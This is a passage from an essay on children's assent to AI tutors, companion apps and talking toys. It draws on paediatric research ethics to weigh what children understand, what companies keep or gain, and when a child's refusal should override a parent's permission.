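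Asking for a definition may not be a fair test, because a seven-year-old may see that the doctors are trying to find something out without having a word for it. Wendler could accept that and lower his age threshold of fourteen without changing his standard. But he could also reply that knowing the purpose of one study is not enough, because a child may repeat that the doctors want to learn about asthma and still assume that everything they do is meant to make her better. Soll and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the children in cancer research did not remember, a few months after joining, that their treatment was research.

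The panel's standard seems right when a review board and a parent have already dealt with what the child cannot understand. She can then give a meaningful yes if she knows what will happen, how it will feel and that she can stop. If nobody has done that, Wendler's standard becomes more reasonable. Maya could rely on her mother and teacher, provided they had looked into the tutor properly. Leo signed up alone, so he would need to understand the risks well enough to judge them for himself.

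## What a child would have to understand about an AI system

Someone has to decide what Leo ought to know before anyone can check whether he understands what he is agreeing to. The federal list of what researchers must explain is a good place to start, since most of it applies to an AI product with small changes.

| What researchers explain | What a child should grasp about an AI product |
|---|---|
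| Purpose | What the product is for, and how its maker earns money, which may depend on how long she uses it |
| Procedures | She is talking to a computer program, which does not care about her as a friend would |
| Risks | It can be wrong even when it sounds sure, she may grow attached to it, and nobody knows some of the long-term effects |
| Benefits | What it is likely to help her with |
| Alternatives | Who or what else could help, such as a teacher, a friend or a book |
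| Confidentiality | The company keeps what she says and may reuse it, and some people can read it or get an alert about it |
| Freedom to refuse or stop | She can say no now or stop later, and she knows how |

The point about procedures has no close equivalent in research, because researchers never have to explain that they are people. The nearest is the mistake of assuming that whatever a doctor does must be for the patient's benefit. A girl who thinks her AI companion likes her could similarly assume that its suggestions are meant to help her, including a suggestion that she stay for another half hour. It is enough for her to know that when the program writes "I missed you", nobody had been missing her. She doesn't have to settle whether a machine could ever feel anything.

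She also has to take these facts in, as *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent to social robots, argues.

### Is it a friend?

Young children credit chatbots with many abilities. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged five and six made up stories with an AI red panda named Fluffo, then answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their own parent could do. Parents scored higher overall, but Fluffo also scored fairly high on perceiving, knowing and understanding things. Some of the children's answers are hard to mark right or wrong, because a program with a microphone does hear, in a sense. The researchers had also introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so the children may have been answering about the character rather than the program.

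Slightly older children have similar ideas. Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study of children aged 6 to 10, in which 46% believed that a voice assistant could think, 65% that it could be a friend and 48% that it would be good company when they were lonely. Those figures might be higher for today's chatbots, which are much more fluent, though children have probably also heard more about AI since then.

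In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), eight children aged 6 to 11 spent two sessions with soft toys that hold conversations. They asked the toys about their birthdays, favourite colours and friends. One girl was disappointed that her toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. But some children also called the toys fake, set them impossible sums and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

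The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes 14 young children playing with one of the same toys. Children hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, warned that this might just reflect their vivid imaginations. Children also talk to teddy bears and kiss them without necessarily believing anything false about them.

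### Knowing the sentence and acting on it

Many children can say that a chatbot is a computer and still treat it like a person. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found this pattern, which it calls "dual consciousness", in eight of them. A child might correctly explain that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it feels happy. Jayathilake and Ma think these children are suspending disbelief rather than confusing fantasy with reality, much as adults do when they cry at a film.

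A child can say "It's a computer" and still count on the program as she would on a friend, so that answer doesn't show that she understands what it is. Another child may chat to it like a friend while knowing exactly what it is. It is more useful to ask about choices in which a false belief could leave her worse off, such as whether she would tell it a secret, or stay up late because she thinks it would be sad if she left.

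Reminding teenagers that AI does not have feelings seems to change how they feel about a chatbot. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 young people aged 11 to 15 read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot told the student that it cared and was always there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated their emotional closeness to the first chatbot at 3.6 and to the second at 2.8. Trust differed less, at about 4.0 for the first and 3.6 for the second, and the difference in perceived helpfulness was not statistically significant.

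The study can't show how much of this was due to the reminder, because the second chatbot was also more impersonal throughout, talking about what research shows and what many students feel. Participants read the conversations rather than having their own, so the study also can't show whether a reminder would still work after many conversations.

Of the 253 young people who expressed a view, 67% also preferred the caring chatbot, 14% preferred the one with the reminder and the rest liked both equally. Leo could know that nobody is there and still enjoy hearing that somebody cares, so this preference doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand. But those who preferred the caring chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the one with the reminder. The differences were about half the normal spread of scores or slightly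 more, although only about 35 young people preferred the chatbot with the reminder. If a company let users choose, the reminder might mostly reach teenagers who had less need of it.

### Can it be wrong?

Some children think AI can reason simply because it is AI. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, ran a booth at a university event where 106 children in grades 3 to 8, roughly aged 8 to 14, solved visual puzzles that researchers also use to test AI. Each child then wrote down whether AI could solve them, and how. Their answers fell into three groups of similar size:

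- **Inherent ability (34 children):** AI can do it because it is smart, or because it is a robot.
- **Following rules (34 children):** AI applies instructions or knowledge that people have given it.
- **Learning from data (38 children):** AI picks up patterns from examples.

Nobody above grade 6 gave the first kind of answer, and the third was the most common by grade 7. The groups are less distinct than they may seem. A child who wrote that people program AI to recognise patterns was put in the third group, while one who wrote that it is "programmed with knowledge" was put in the second. The kinds of AI that children had used made no statistically detectable difference to their answers, so a child may use a chatbot for a long time without learning how it works.

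Maya can know that her tutor makes mistakes without having the right theory of how it works. She can learn that it mishears words the same way she learns that her grandmother's phone does. The worrying view is that AI is simply smart, because a child who holds it has no particular reason to expect mistakes.

Children can also underestimate AI. In an earlier session, the same team asked eight children to invent puzzles that would be easy for them and hard for AI. Several chose jokes, feelings and relationships, which current chatbots discuss fluently. A boy who has learned that computers can't talk about feelings may decide, when a companion app does it well, that this one really understands him. Anyone who tells him that the app is a computer should also tell him that it can sound very much like someone who understands.

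Asking children whether a chatbot is trustworthy may not reveal much about what they understand. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build their own. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some of the younger group deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they did what they were built to do. The older students connected trust with being open about limits. The comparison is tentative because only 39 of the students were over nine. Still, a ten-year-old who tells a teacher that a chatbot can be trusted may mean that it does what it was built to do, not that its answers are right.

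The product can help by sounding less sure. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. This would probably help Maya more than a warning in September that AI makes mistakes, because she would see it while reading a particular answer.

### Where the words go

In the 2021 study of voice assistants, 41% of the children thought they could trust one with a secret. The eight children who played with the AI toys also completed comics, including one in which a toy repeated a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew the toy in the trash, and a girl wanted it to apologise and decided not to tell it secrets in future.

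These children clearly cared about privacy, at least after the story showed them the toy giving the secret away. A company's copy of a conversation is much harder to notice than that. The toy's mobile app recorded the children's conversations and the researchers read them there, so a parent with access to the app could presumably read them too.

It is also hard for a child to know when a toy is recording. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. One toy listened only while the user held down a button. Another kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking, and a third listened all the time and surprised the testers by joining a nearby conversation.

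The recordings may then go to other companies. According to the Michigan Journal of Public Affairs' *You've Got A Friend In Me* (2025), toy companies use outside contractors to transcribe speech, and data protection varies between contractors. The National (2025) reports that the maker of the toy robot Miko warned that it might share some data with game developers and advertising partners. The Cambridge team found that many toys' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. Without those details, parents can't fully explain the practices to their children.

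When it is known how a company handles children's data, a child can understand what matters without knowing what a server is. A teacher could say, "The company keeps a recording of your voice, and people you've never met might listen to it." The child should also know whether the company trains its models on their chats, and that deleting a chat from a phone may not delete the company's copy.

Leo should also know who might get an alert. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed parents and experts in developmental psychology and showed them real conversations between young people and AI characters. The experts preferred to alert others only in a crisis, while parents wanted to hear about a wider range of subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying. If Leo knows that his parents could get an alert, he may write less about the things they most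 need to know. But if he finds out afterwards, he may stop confiding in anyone involved, as the girl in the toy study planned to do. It seems better to tell him the rule beforehand and keep it narrow enough for him to accept.

### Who gains

Another of the comics showed a toy that had forgotten a child's friends and asked for a subscription to extend its memory. One girl asked the toy whether she really needed to pay $4.99 a month. She understood that someone wanted her money, but she bargained with the toy as if it had set the price. During play, two boys described a toy as "advertising" when it kept sending them to its app.

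The evidence is thin and comes from very few children, but it suggests that children can recognise a sales pitch more easily than the company behind it. The company's interest in long conversations is harder to spot because nobody asks the child for anything. Radesky and colleagues warn that a company could put a paywall between a child and a chatbot she has become attached to, and note that some platforms already use chatbot conversations to target advertisements. If someone says plainly that the company earns more when she comes back every night, a fourteen-year-old can understand that as easily as the idea that a shop wants customers.

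Participants in Yu's study suggested that companies explain why they designed a character as they did, and provide a card listing the character's age, values and likely behaviour. A card could help Leo choose between characters, but it would help him less if it described the character as loyal and a good listener and left out how the company makes money.

### What nobody can tell Leo

Leo may reasonably want to know how a year of evening conversations will affect him, but nobody can tell him. Most of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed lasted one session or a few. Kim, Xie and Yang cite a longer study of how people bond with chatbots, but it lasted only a week.

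US medical research regulations deal with this by requiring researchers, where relevant, to say that a procedure may involve risks nobody can currently foresee, and to promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. The promise is probably more useful to a child than the warning, because it means somebody will keep looking. If the company behind Leo's app learned from its own data that heavy users were sleeping badly, a promise like this would oblige it to tell him.

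Even a seven-year-old understands that adults don't know everything, but it is less clear how a child can take "we don't know" into account when deciding whether to assent. The pie charts that helped children understand chances in Ulph's experiment would not help, because nobody knows the chances of harm. A teenager who already likes the app may hear "nobody knows whether this is harmful" as "it's probably fine", and his mother may hear it as "it's probably dangerous", though neither has much reason to be sure.

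Leo could make better use of the uncertainty if he knew what to watch for. Someone could tell him that the effects of using a companion every night are unknown, and ask him to pick two signs that would make him take a week off, such as staying up later than he meant to or turning down plans with friends. Maya is nine and should not have to worry about this. Her teacher could say, "We think this will help you read, and we're going to check after the holidays," which is honest about the uncertainty and leaves the adults responsible for finding out.

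### Letting a language model explain

A busy teacher can't explain all this to thirty children one at a time. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) suggests a possible solution for hospitals, where a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help explain treatment to children and their parents.

Emily, an invented patient, is an eleven-year-old gymnast with a curved spine. Her surgeons recommend an operation. Her father agrees, but her mother would rather continue with a brace. Emily goes quiet at appointments. Over several weeks at home, she asks the AI system whether she will be able to carry her school backpack and return to some form of exercise, and it helps her write a list of questions for her surgeon. Her parents use it separately, and the medical team can read all the conversations.

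Allen and colleagues want the system to assist doctors, who would remain responsible for judging whether a child is competent and for obtaining valid consent. A parent would have to authorise its use by a child under 16. In England and Wales, a child under 16 whom doctors judge mature enough to consent to treatment could decide whether to involve her parents in these conversations. Patients aged 16 or 17 could agree to use the system themselves.

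Much of this would suit Maya. She could ask the same question five times without holding up the class, and get an answer in words she knows. She might also ask things she would be embarrassed to ask in front of her friends. But the method is odd when it is used to explain an AI, because Maya would have to talk to one before deciding whether she wanted to. An adult could deal with that by first telling her what the explainer is and who will read her questions. The customisable avatars that Allen and colleagues mention are a bigger problem. They may make a hospital less frightening, but a cheerful cartoon character is a poor choice for explaining that the program is not a friend.

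The explanation may also be wrong, because a language model has no special knowledge of how the company that made it stores recordings or who reads them. It can describe these things reliably only if the company gives it accurate information, and even then someone should check its answers.

Conflict of interest is harder to fix. Emily's surgeons recommended the operation, so her hospital isn't neutral, but they have a professional duty to her and meet her in person. If Leo's companion explained itself, the explanation would come from a company that gains when he says yes, in the voice of a character he already likes. The company could also test different explanations and keep the one the most teenagers accept. It could get them to agree without saying anything false, by putting the benefits first and describing the rest in a friendly tone.

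It would be better for the explanation to come from someone with nothing to gain, as the National Commission wanted for the advocate in research. A school district or a nonprofit could write it, run it on a different company's model and judge it by what children understand afterwards, regardless of whether they accept or refuse. A fixed format would also help, because a company has less room to slant a label if someone else decides what goes on it. One of the child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted something like a nutrition label that children would see before they started a chat.

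The product still has a role, because nobody else is there at eleven at night. Another expert in the same study wanted chatbots to remind children that they don't know everything about them. Leo's app could give that reminder in wording an outsider had approved, and leave the full explanation to someone else.

### Questions for Maya and Leo

The questions below are about what would happen in a particular situation, because children can often answer that without being able to define anything. They are a starting point, and anyone who plans to rely on them should first test them with children. The acceptable answers are based on the assumption that Maya's teacher and the company can listen to her recordings, and that the company whose AI Leo uses charges a subscription, lets some staff read chats, keeps copies for a while after users delete them and doesn't alert anyone in a crisis.

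Maya's teacher would ask her questions aloud, and any wording with the right idea would do.

| Question for Maya | Acceptable answer | Answer that needs more explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If you were away for a week, would the tutor miss you? | "No, it's a computer." "It might say so, but it wouldn't really." | "Yes, it would be lonely." |
| It says you read a word wrong, but you think you read it right. What could you do? | "Ask my teacher, because it might have heard me wrong." | "I must be wrong. It knows everything." |
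| Who could listen to your reading after today? | "You, and people at the company." | "Nobody." "Only the tablet." |
| What can you do if you don't want to read to it? | "Tell you, and read with someone else." | "I have to, or I'll get in trouble." |

The last question matters most for Maya, and her answer will be right only if the school actually lets her read with someone else. If she gets the question about recordings wrong, her teacher can explain again, and her mother can decide about the recordings in the meantime.

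Leo should answer in his own words, to a person or an explainer that doesn't belong to the company.

| Question for Leo | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| The app writes, "I was worried about you today." Was anyone worried? | No. The program produces caring words, and he can like them and still know that. |
| It tells you that your brother is jealous of you. How would it know? | It has only heard Leo's side, and it could be wrong. |
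| You delete last night's chat. Who might still have it? | The company, for a while, and some of its staff may already have read it. |
| You write that you are thinking of hurting yourself. Who will come to help? | Nobody, unless he tells a person or calls a crisis line himself. |
| Why might the company want you to talk for longer? | He is more likely to keep paying if using the app becomes a habit. |
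| What do scientists know about using a companion every night for a year? | Very little. "It's safe" and "it's harmful" both claim too much. |
| What would make you take a break, and how would you do it? | Any definite sign that he would notice, and the steps for stopping or cancelling. |

Leo should be able to answer all seven questions before he agrees on his own. The one about hurting himself is the most urgent, because if he gets it wrong, he could wait for help that nobody has sent.

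## When a child's refusal should override a parent's permission

Maya could answer all four of her teacher's questions correctly and then say she would rather not read to the tutor. Her mother has signed the form and the district has paid for the software. In a study, Maya's refusal would usually override her mother's permission.

### Either no is enough

Under the research rules, a child's refusal can keep her out of a study her parents have allowed, but she cannot join one they have refused. The European Commission's *Ethical considerations for clinical trials on medicinal products conducted with minors* (2017) asks researchers to try to resolve disagreements within a family, and to take a child seriously when she wants to join against her parents' wishes. If the family still disagrees, "the dissent of either party is decisive".

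Letting a child's refusal override a parent's permission makes sense when the child loses nothing by staying out. If a healthy girl refuses to give blood for a study, refusing doesn't affect her health, so following the more cautious person's decision does no harm. It makes less sense when she would miss something she needs.

The National Commission let parents override a small child's objection, as an exception, when a study offered important benefits that were unavailable elsewhere. Its example was a new drug that doctors could not yet prescribe outside a trial. Parents could legally override a school-age child too, but the Commission thought this became harder to justify as the child matured. It suggested that a third party discuss the disagreement with everyone involved. The current federal rules keep this exception.

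Other guidelines are stricter. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), also require a clear prospect of benefit. The child's doctor and parent must both consider the experimental treatment her best medical option. The European Commission's recommendations require researchers to respect a child's explicit refusal even in emergency trials. These trials must offer a direct benefit and can start before anyone has consented, because a child may need treatment within minutes.

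The philosopher Eric Chwang points out that a drug can offer a child a prospect of benefit without a net benefit, since it might help her a little and make her miserable for weeks. Review boards are supposed to check that the benefit justifies the risk, which partly answers this worry, but they mostly judge it for children in general. Kantin notes in *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice* that a child's great fear of needles is a reason to leave that child out of a study that is low-risk for most others.

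In *Assent in paediatric research*, Wendler accepts that a board may waive assent under the exception but thinks researchers should respect sustained dissent even then. Taken literally, this would let a four-year-old refuse the only drug that might save her life, and few parents would accept that. His view is more plausible for smaller benefits, and a lot depends on how long a child must keep objecting before her dissent counts as sustained.

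### Judgement or distress

Waligora and colleagues distinguish two models of why a child's objection counts. It counts in the capacity model because she can judge what the researchers are offering, and in the distress model because forcing her to continue would hurt her. The distress model requires only that she have a preference and be able to show it, with or without words.

A two-year-old who screams when the table slides into a brain scanner can't judge the study, so on the capacity model her screaming counts for little. On the distress model, the researchers should stop once they have checked that she isn't just hungry or looking for her father. The distress model requires so little understanding that philosophers have asked whether it should protect animals too, and one article Kantin cites is about whether a chimpanzee can say no.

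A ten-year-old might calmly decline to spit into a tube because he believes the scientists could use his saliva to make a copy of him. He has misunderstood the study, so his refusal carries little weight under the capacity model. He also has no distress to relieve, though he might if someone tried to make him spit. Read strictly, neither model protects him very well.

Waligora and colleagues describe taking part in research that offers no direct benefit as supererogatory, meaning that it is good to do but nobody has a duty to do it. If a researcher asks a competent woman for a blood sample, she is entitled to refuse without learning anything about the study. If her uninformed refusal counts, it is hard to see why the boy's shouldn't. The researcher can tell him that nobody is going to copy him, but should accept his refusal if he still says no.

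The argument works only for things a child has no duty to do, which matters a great deal once the child is at school.

### Telling a lasting no from a bad morning

Sustained dissent is an objection that persists after explanation and reassurance. Adults can't recognise it from a single moment, so they need to know what to do between a child's first protest and the decision to stop.

The European Commission recommends comparing the burden a child is experiencing with the burden the researchers expected. For example, they would expect a child to wince at a needle, but not to panic at the sight of the clinic. The researchers should talk to her parents, who usually know best what her behaviour means, and try to make the procedure easier. If she still objects, she doesn't have to give a reason. Kantin mentions a different view, held by the bioethicist Steven Joffe, that a child's reason should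 affect whether her refusal is respected. It is still worth asking for her reason, because the adults may be able to fix the problem.

Nicholl, Evelegh and colleagues (2020), in *Using a Respectful Approach to Child-centred Healthcare (ReACH)*, tried something similar with 49 healthy Australian children aged four to six in a trial about dairy fat. Each clinic visit began with 15 to 20 minutes of play. The researchers explained honestly what each test was for, avoided offering rewards, and were supposed to stop if a child was still unwilling after a pause to find out what she understood. Even so, 92% of the children gave blood at the start of the trial and 87% at the end. Respecting dissent need not leave a study with too few participants, although there was no comparison group and parents had volunteered the children. Once a child had agreed, the team also tried to maintain what it called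 "confident momentum" to minimise doubt, which may have calmed some children and made it harder for others to speak up.

Many children don't say no in words. *Challenges for consent and community engagement* describes a trial in Kenyan schools in which some children cried, refused to go to the screening room or ran out of class when the study team arrived. Nicholl and colleagues count passivity and avoiding eye contact as possible signs of dissent when they are unusual for the child. According to *A Tale of Two Capacities*, Canadian research guidelines list embarrassment, anxiety, depression and acute stress among the signs of distress. Embarrassment is probably the most common of these in a classroom.

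Silence is the hardest response to interpret. *Personalized assent for pediatric biobanks* recommends extreme caution when a child stays silent, because even children who know they can refuse find it hard. Younger children may not know they can, which Weisleder suggests is one reason they dissent less often than adolescents. In the older Kenyan classes, one child's refusal sometimes led others to refuse too. Some of those children may have only then learned that they could refuse, though a teacher might dismiss their refusals as copying.

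Maya's teacher would have to interpret much smaller signs than running out of class:

| What Maya does | What it might mean | What her teacher could try |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in a whisper | She is shy, or embarrassed in front of her friends | Let her read in the library for a few days |
| Slumps and sighs | She is bored | Offer a better story, and see if she sighs at paper books too |
| "Forgets" her headphones three days running | She is avoiding the tutor | Ask her privately what the worst part is |
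| Cries, or says she feels sick before each session | She is distressed | Stop for now, and call her mother |

If a change of story or room solves the problem, Maya was not refusing the tutor itself. If she still avoids it after two weeks of honest attempts to help, her teacher should treat that as sustained dissent, even if Maya has never said no. A child who cries every day shouldn't have to wait two weeks.

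### Maya refuses, and a helper is free

Suppose Maya keeps refusing, and a classroom helper already teaches the same lessons to a small group and has room for one more. The exception clearly doesn't apply, so under research standards her refusal would override her mother's permission.

Children refuse schoolwork every day, and adults rightly overrule them. A nine-year-old has to do fractions even when she doesn't want to. The argument that children may refuse to do favours for others doesn't apply here, because learning fractions isn't a favour to anyone else. Children also need to learn to read, and a school that excused them from it would be failing them.

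Maya could fairly reply that she is refusing only to read to this program, not to read at all, but that distinction alone isn't enough to justify her refusal. Teachers choose the materials as well as the subject, and no one can teach a class of thirty if every child can veto the textbook. If the tutor stored nothing and Maya disliked it only because it made her work harder than the helper did, her teacher could kindly tell her to carry on.

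Besides requiring effort, however, the tutor records Maya's voice for a company, and nobody yet knows how a year of using it will affect her. A pupil owes her school a reasonable attempt at learning, but it is hard to see why she must also accept the recording and the unknown effects, particularly when someone down the corridor can teach her without them. She has no duty to help the company improve its product, so she can refuse that even for a bad reason or no reason.

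A sustained refusal should override a parent's permission here, because honouring it puts very little burden on the school and Maya loses no learning. But if twenty children wanted the one helper, the school would have to ration her time, and could reasonably give it first to the most upset children.

The child's teacher would hear the refusal first, but the teacher also has to make the software work for the rest of the class. A school could tell children at the start of the year that they can also take a refusal to the librarian or the counsellor, and give that person the authority to move a child to the other group.

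### Who can opt out at school now

American schools have been arguing about this all year, but mostly about what parents may refuse. DeRadke, a parent quoted in the Albuquerque Journal (2026), objected that an AI tool called Amira had collected her child's biometric data for a year without her knowledge. She still wanted her child tested, but hoped the district would let families choose traditional testing instead of AI. This is close to Maya's case, except that the objection is the parent's.

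The school board in Lower Merion, a wealthy district near Philadelphia, was considering repealing a policy that let parents opt their children out of digital devices during the school day. Over 600 people signed a petition to keep it. According to The Star's *Some parents don't want their kids to use tech at school* (2026), the district replied that it could not let hundreds of pupils opt out of technology essential to the curriculum. One parent at the board meeting asked what those pupils would do instead. A school that builds every lesson around a program will have no good answer, so it needs to plan the alternative before it buys the program.

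A bill in Vermont would let parents and teachers decline classroom technology. A model policy from the parents' group Moms for Liberty would require schools to get a parent's written agreement before a pupil used AI, and the parent could withdraw it at any time without the pupil losing marks. Neither proposal, as described, gives the pupil a right to refuse.

The two largest US school districts have instead restricted AI for whole groups of pupils. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that in September New York City blocked it for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles suspended it on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. According to K-12 Dive, Los Angeles had previously allowed pupils aged 13 and over to use approved tools if they had taken a digital citizenship course and reviewed the district's rules. A ban protects a child who would have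 been too shy to refuse, but it also takes an AI tutor away from a child who likes it and learns from it, without anyone asking her.

Teenagers have asked for their own right to refuse AI in schoolwork. In July, 98 high school students representing all 50 states met in Boston to write a policy on AI in schools (Langreo, 2026, *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes*). Under their framework, a student could refuse to use AI for an assignment that required it and get a different assignment, and schools would have procedures for opting out. The framework has no legal force, and the students who wrote it were all much older than Maya. But young children have opinions about AI in school too. At the Lower Merion meeting, a second-grader named Lillian Keshet complained about the writing suggestions she got from Google's software, telling the board, "I'm a pretty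 good writer by myself."

### The tutor is the only help there is

Suppose instead that Maya has dyslexia, and the tutor is the only program in the district that teaches reading the way she needs. There is no specialist, and the classroom helper has no training in dyslexia. Maya hates the tutor, but her mother wants her to continue.

This is probably the closest a school will come to the research exception. Learning to read is certainly important to her well-being. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs, and warned against discarding them along with the rest.

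Whether the exception applies depends partly on the quality of the evidence. CIOMS would want a clear prospect of benefit, so a company's assurance that its tutor suits every kind of learner would not be enough. The school should look for results from children with dyslexia.

It also matters why there is no other help. An experimental drug may be available only in a trial because regulators have not approved it, whereas the tutor may be the only help available because the district let its reading specialist go and bought software. A district that cancels the alternative should not then be able to overrule a nine-year-old by using the exception for children who have no other help. If the district could hire a specialist for two afternoons a week, the exception does not apply, although Maya still needs something to do until the specialist arrives.

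If the benefit is real and there is no alternative, I think Maya's mother and the school may overrule her at first. They could set a six-week trial, with shorter sessions and a private room, and tell her honestly that she has to try it. If she is still miserable after that, they should stop, as Wendler would recommend. There is a practical reason to stop as well as a moral one. A drug can work on a child who did not want it, but a reading program works only if she reads, and she can sit in front of it for a year without trying. She might also learn to hate reading, and then Chwang's point would apply, because a tutor that improved her spelling but put her off books could easily leave her worse off.

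The National Commission's third party would be useful here because Maya's teacher and mother both want her to continue. Someone else should hear her side, such as a reading specialist from another school who has no stake in the software. US schools already hold meetings with parents to plan the education of a child with a disability, and Maya could attend part of hers. If the adults overrule her, they owe her an apology, as a doctor would.

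### The toy on the shelf

A father buys his four-year-old a talking toy rabbit that asks her questions and remembers the answers. She dislikes it and puts it in the wardrobe under a blanket. He takes it out because it cost a lot and he thinks it is good for her vocabulary.

If the rabbit only bores her, there is hardly a conflict, because she can ignore it as children ignore most of their toys. Her refusal matters once he insists that she talk to it, or leaves it switched on in her bedroom when it frightens her.

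The four-year-old could not meaningfully assent to the rabbit, so a strict capacity model would give her little protection. The distress model protects her, because putting the rabbit under a blanket is a fairly clear way for a child her age to object. According to the European Commission, children begin to be able to form an opinion at three or four, and children of two to five can express resistance that goes beyond ordinary discomfort. The exception clearly does not apply, because her father can improve her vocabulary by talking to her.

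When a child refuses an AI toy at home, the parent whose permission she would override may be the only person who can hear her refusal. The CIOMS guidelines require a researcher to refuse parents who press for an experimental treatment against their child's wishes if the researcher believes the treatment isn't in the child's best clinical interest. Nobody has that job at home, and it would be absurd to appoint someone over a toy. A grandparent or a nursery teacher might speak up. The maker could help by giving the toy an off switch that a four-year-old can find and work. Having the toy listen for signs of distress would be much worse, because it would have to record more of a child who already wants it to stop.

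### Leo wants the app but not the audience

Leo's parents finally ask which app he uses. After a long argument, they say he can keep it if they can read his conversations. He wants to keep using the companion but refuses to be monitored.

Leo and his parents can each block the other if the logic of research applies. His parents can refuse to let him use the app unmonitored, he can refuse to use it monitored, and if nobody gives way, he doesn't use it. That respects both refusals, but it is little comfort to Leo, who talks to the companion every night. If he agrees to the monitoring because he can't bear to lose the companion, his agreement will mean little. Still, parents often attach conditions to what they allow, and it isn't unjust to let a teenager borrow the car only if he is home by eleven.

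The research guidelines partly support his parents. Under the CIOMS guidelines, a parent who permits a child to join a study should generally have a reasonable chance to observe it, so that the parent can withdraw the child if necessary. The National Commission wanted parents involved enough to understand how the research was affecting their child and to step in, but it recognised that their presence might not be feasible or warranted in much behavioural research, especially with older children.

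Leo's parents could probably step in without reading every conversation. They could know how long and how late he talks to the AI, and get an alert in an emergency. A transcript would also show them what he thinks of them and whom he likes at school, while watching a nurse take a child's blood reveals nothing comparable.

Leo's refusal counts under the capacity model because he is calm, knows what his parents want to see, and has reasons that would be good ones for an adult. Under something like the research exception, his parents could override it only if reading his chats were the only way to secure an important benefit for him. General worry doesn't meet that standard, because they can limit his hours or talk to him. Learning that he had written about killing himself might meet it. They could then read what they needed to keep him safe, and should tell him they were doing so.

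Secret monitoring denies a child the chance to refuse. The European Commission recommends that researchers be open with adolescents about what they will disclose to parents, particularly on subjects such as drugs, sex and violence. Parents could reasonably be just as open about what they monitor. Schools also have reason to be careful about secret monitoring. In 2010, the Lower Merion school district paid $610,000 to settle lawsuits by two students who alleged that it had spied on them through the webcams of their school laptops.

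Leo's parents will find it hard to judge his refusal fairly when they are the ones he is refusing. For studies that go ahead without a parent's permission, CIOMS suggests that a child might choose a relative, trusted friend or family doctor to represent him. Leo could similarly have emergency alerts go to his aunt, after agreeing with her on what she would pass on to his parents. They would have to trust her judgement, but they might well find that easier than trusting the app.

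## Agreement that continues and the freedom to stop

Suppose Leo's parents accept the arrangement with his aunt, and in October he agrees to keep using his companion on those terms. By March the company may have replaced the AI model behind it, and he may be telling it things he would not have told anyone in the autumn. His agreement in October is then a poor guide to whether he still agrees. Researchers who run long studies with children have the same problem, and many now seek ongoing assent, which means rechecking a child's agreement over time and letting her withdraw it.

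### Eleven children and a cartoon cat

Children often find out what they have agreed to only by doing it. Kim and Sohanchyk (2022), in *Exploring Children's Engagement in Monitoring Indoor Air Quality*, recruited 11 children aged six to eight and put a tablet displaying the air quality in each child's home. A cartoon cat walked around happily when the air was good and looked ill when it was bad. Every two weeks, for up to 16 weeks, a researcher interviewed each child by video for at least half an hour.

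The children and their parents had all agreed in writing, but four children left, two after one interview and two after three. All four were six years old, while only two of the seven who stayed were that young. Nothing had gone wrong, but the four had lost interest or had never had much, probably because a six-year-old can look forward to a cat on a tablet without being able to imagine what a third long conversation about air would be like.

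When a child answered "I do not know" to most of the questions, the researchers explained that it was fine to stop, without waiting for the child to ask. They also gave out gift cards worth up to $160, in proportion to how long each child took part, so a family whose child left early still received part of the money.

In CITI Program's *Rethinking Child Assent Practices*, a podcast episode for people who work in research, David Coker of West Liberty University argued that researchers should teach children how to opt out or ask for a break. Some researchers worry that children who know they can leave will do so, but Coker said that children who have agreed almost always stay to the end. He may be too optimistic about projects that last for months, at least with six-year-olds, since the air-quality study lost more than a third of its children. High retention is also little reassurance if the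 children don't know they can leave.

Children's abilities also change during a long project. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues note that many children with cancer feel overwhelmed early in treatment but can often handle complex decisions later. Children may also hide their fear to protect their parents, so a child who wants to leave can look content. Maya could have a much milder version of this problem if her mother tells everyone how well she is reading, because she may then not want to mention that she dreads the tutor.

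### Pictures, short questions and stop signals

*Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-year British project in which researchers designed games about the law with more than 600 children, mostly in schools. At first they asked every child to sign a form. The children were so keen to start that they signed without question, so the team stopped asking those under 13 for signatures. Instead, the researchers went through an "assent mat", a set of laminated pictures, with the children at the start of every session. The pictures prompted the researchers to ask whether the children were happy to be there and had any questions, and to explain what would stay private, how the session would be recorded and how a child could stop.

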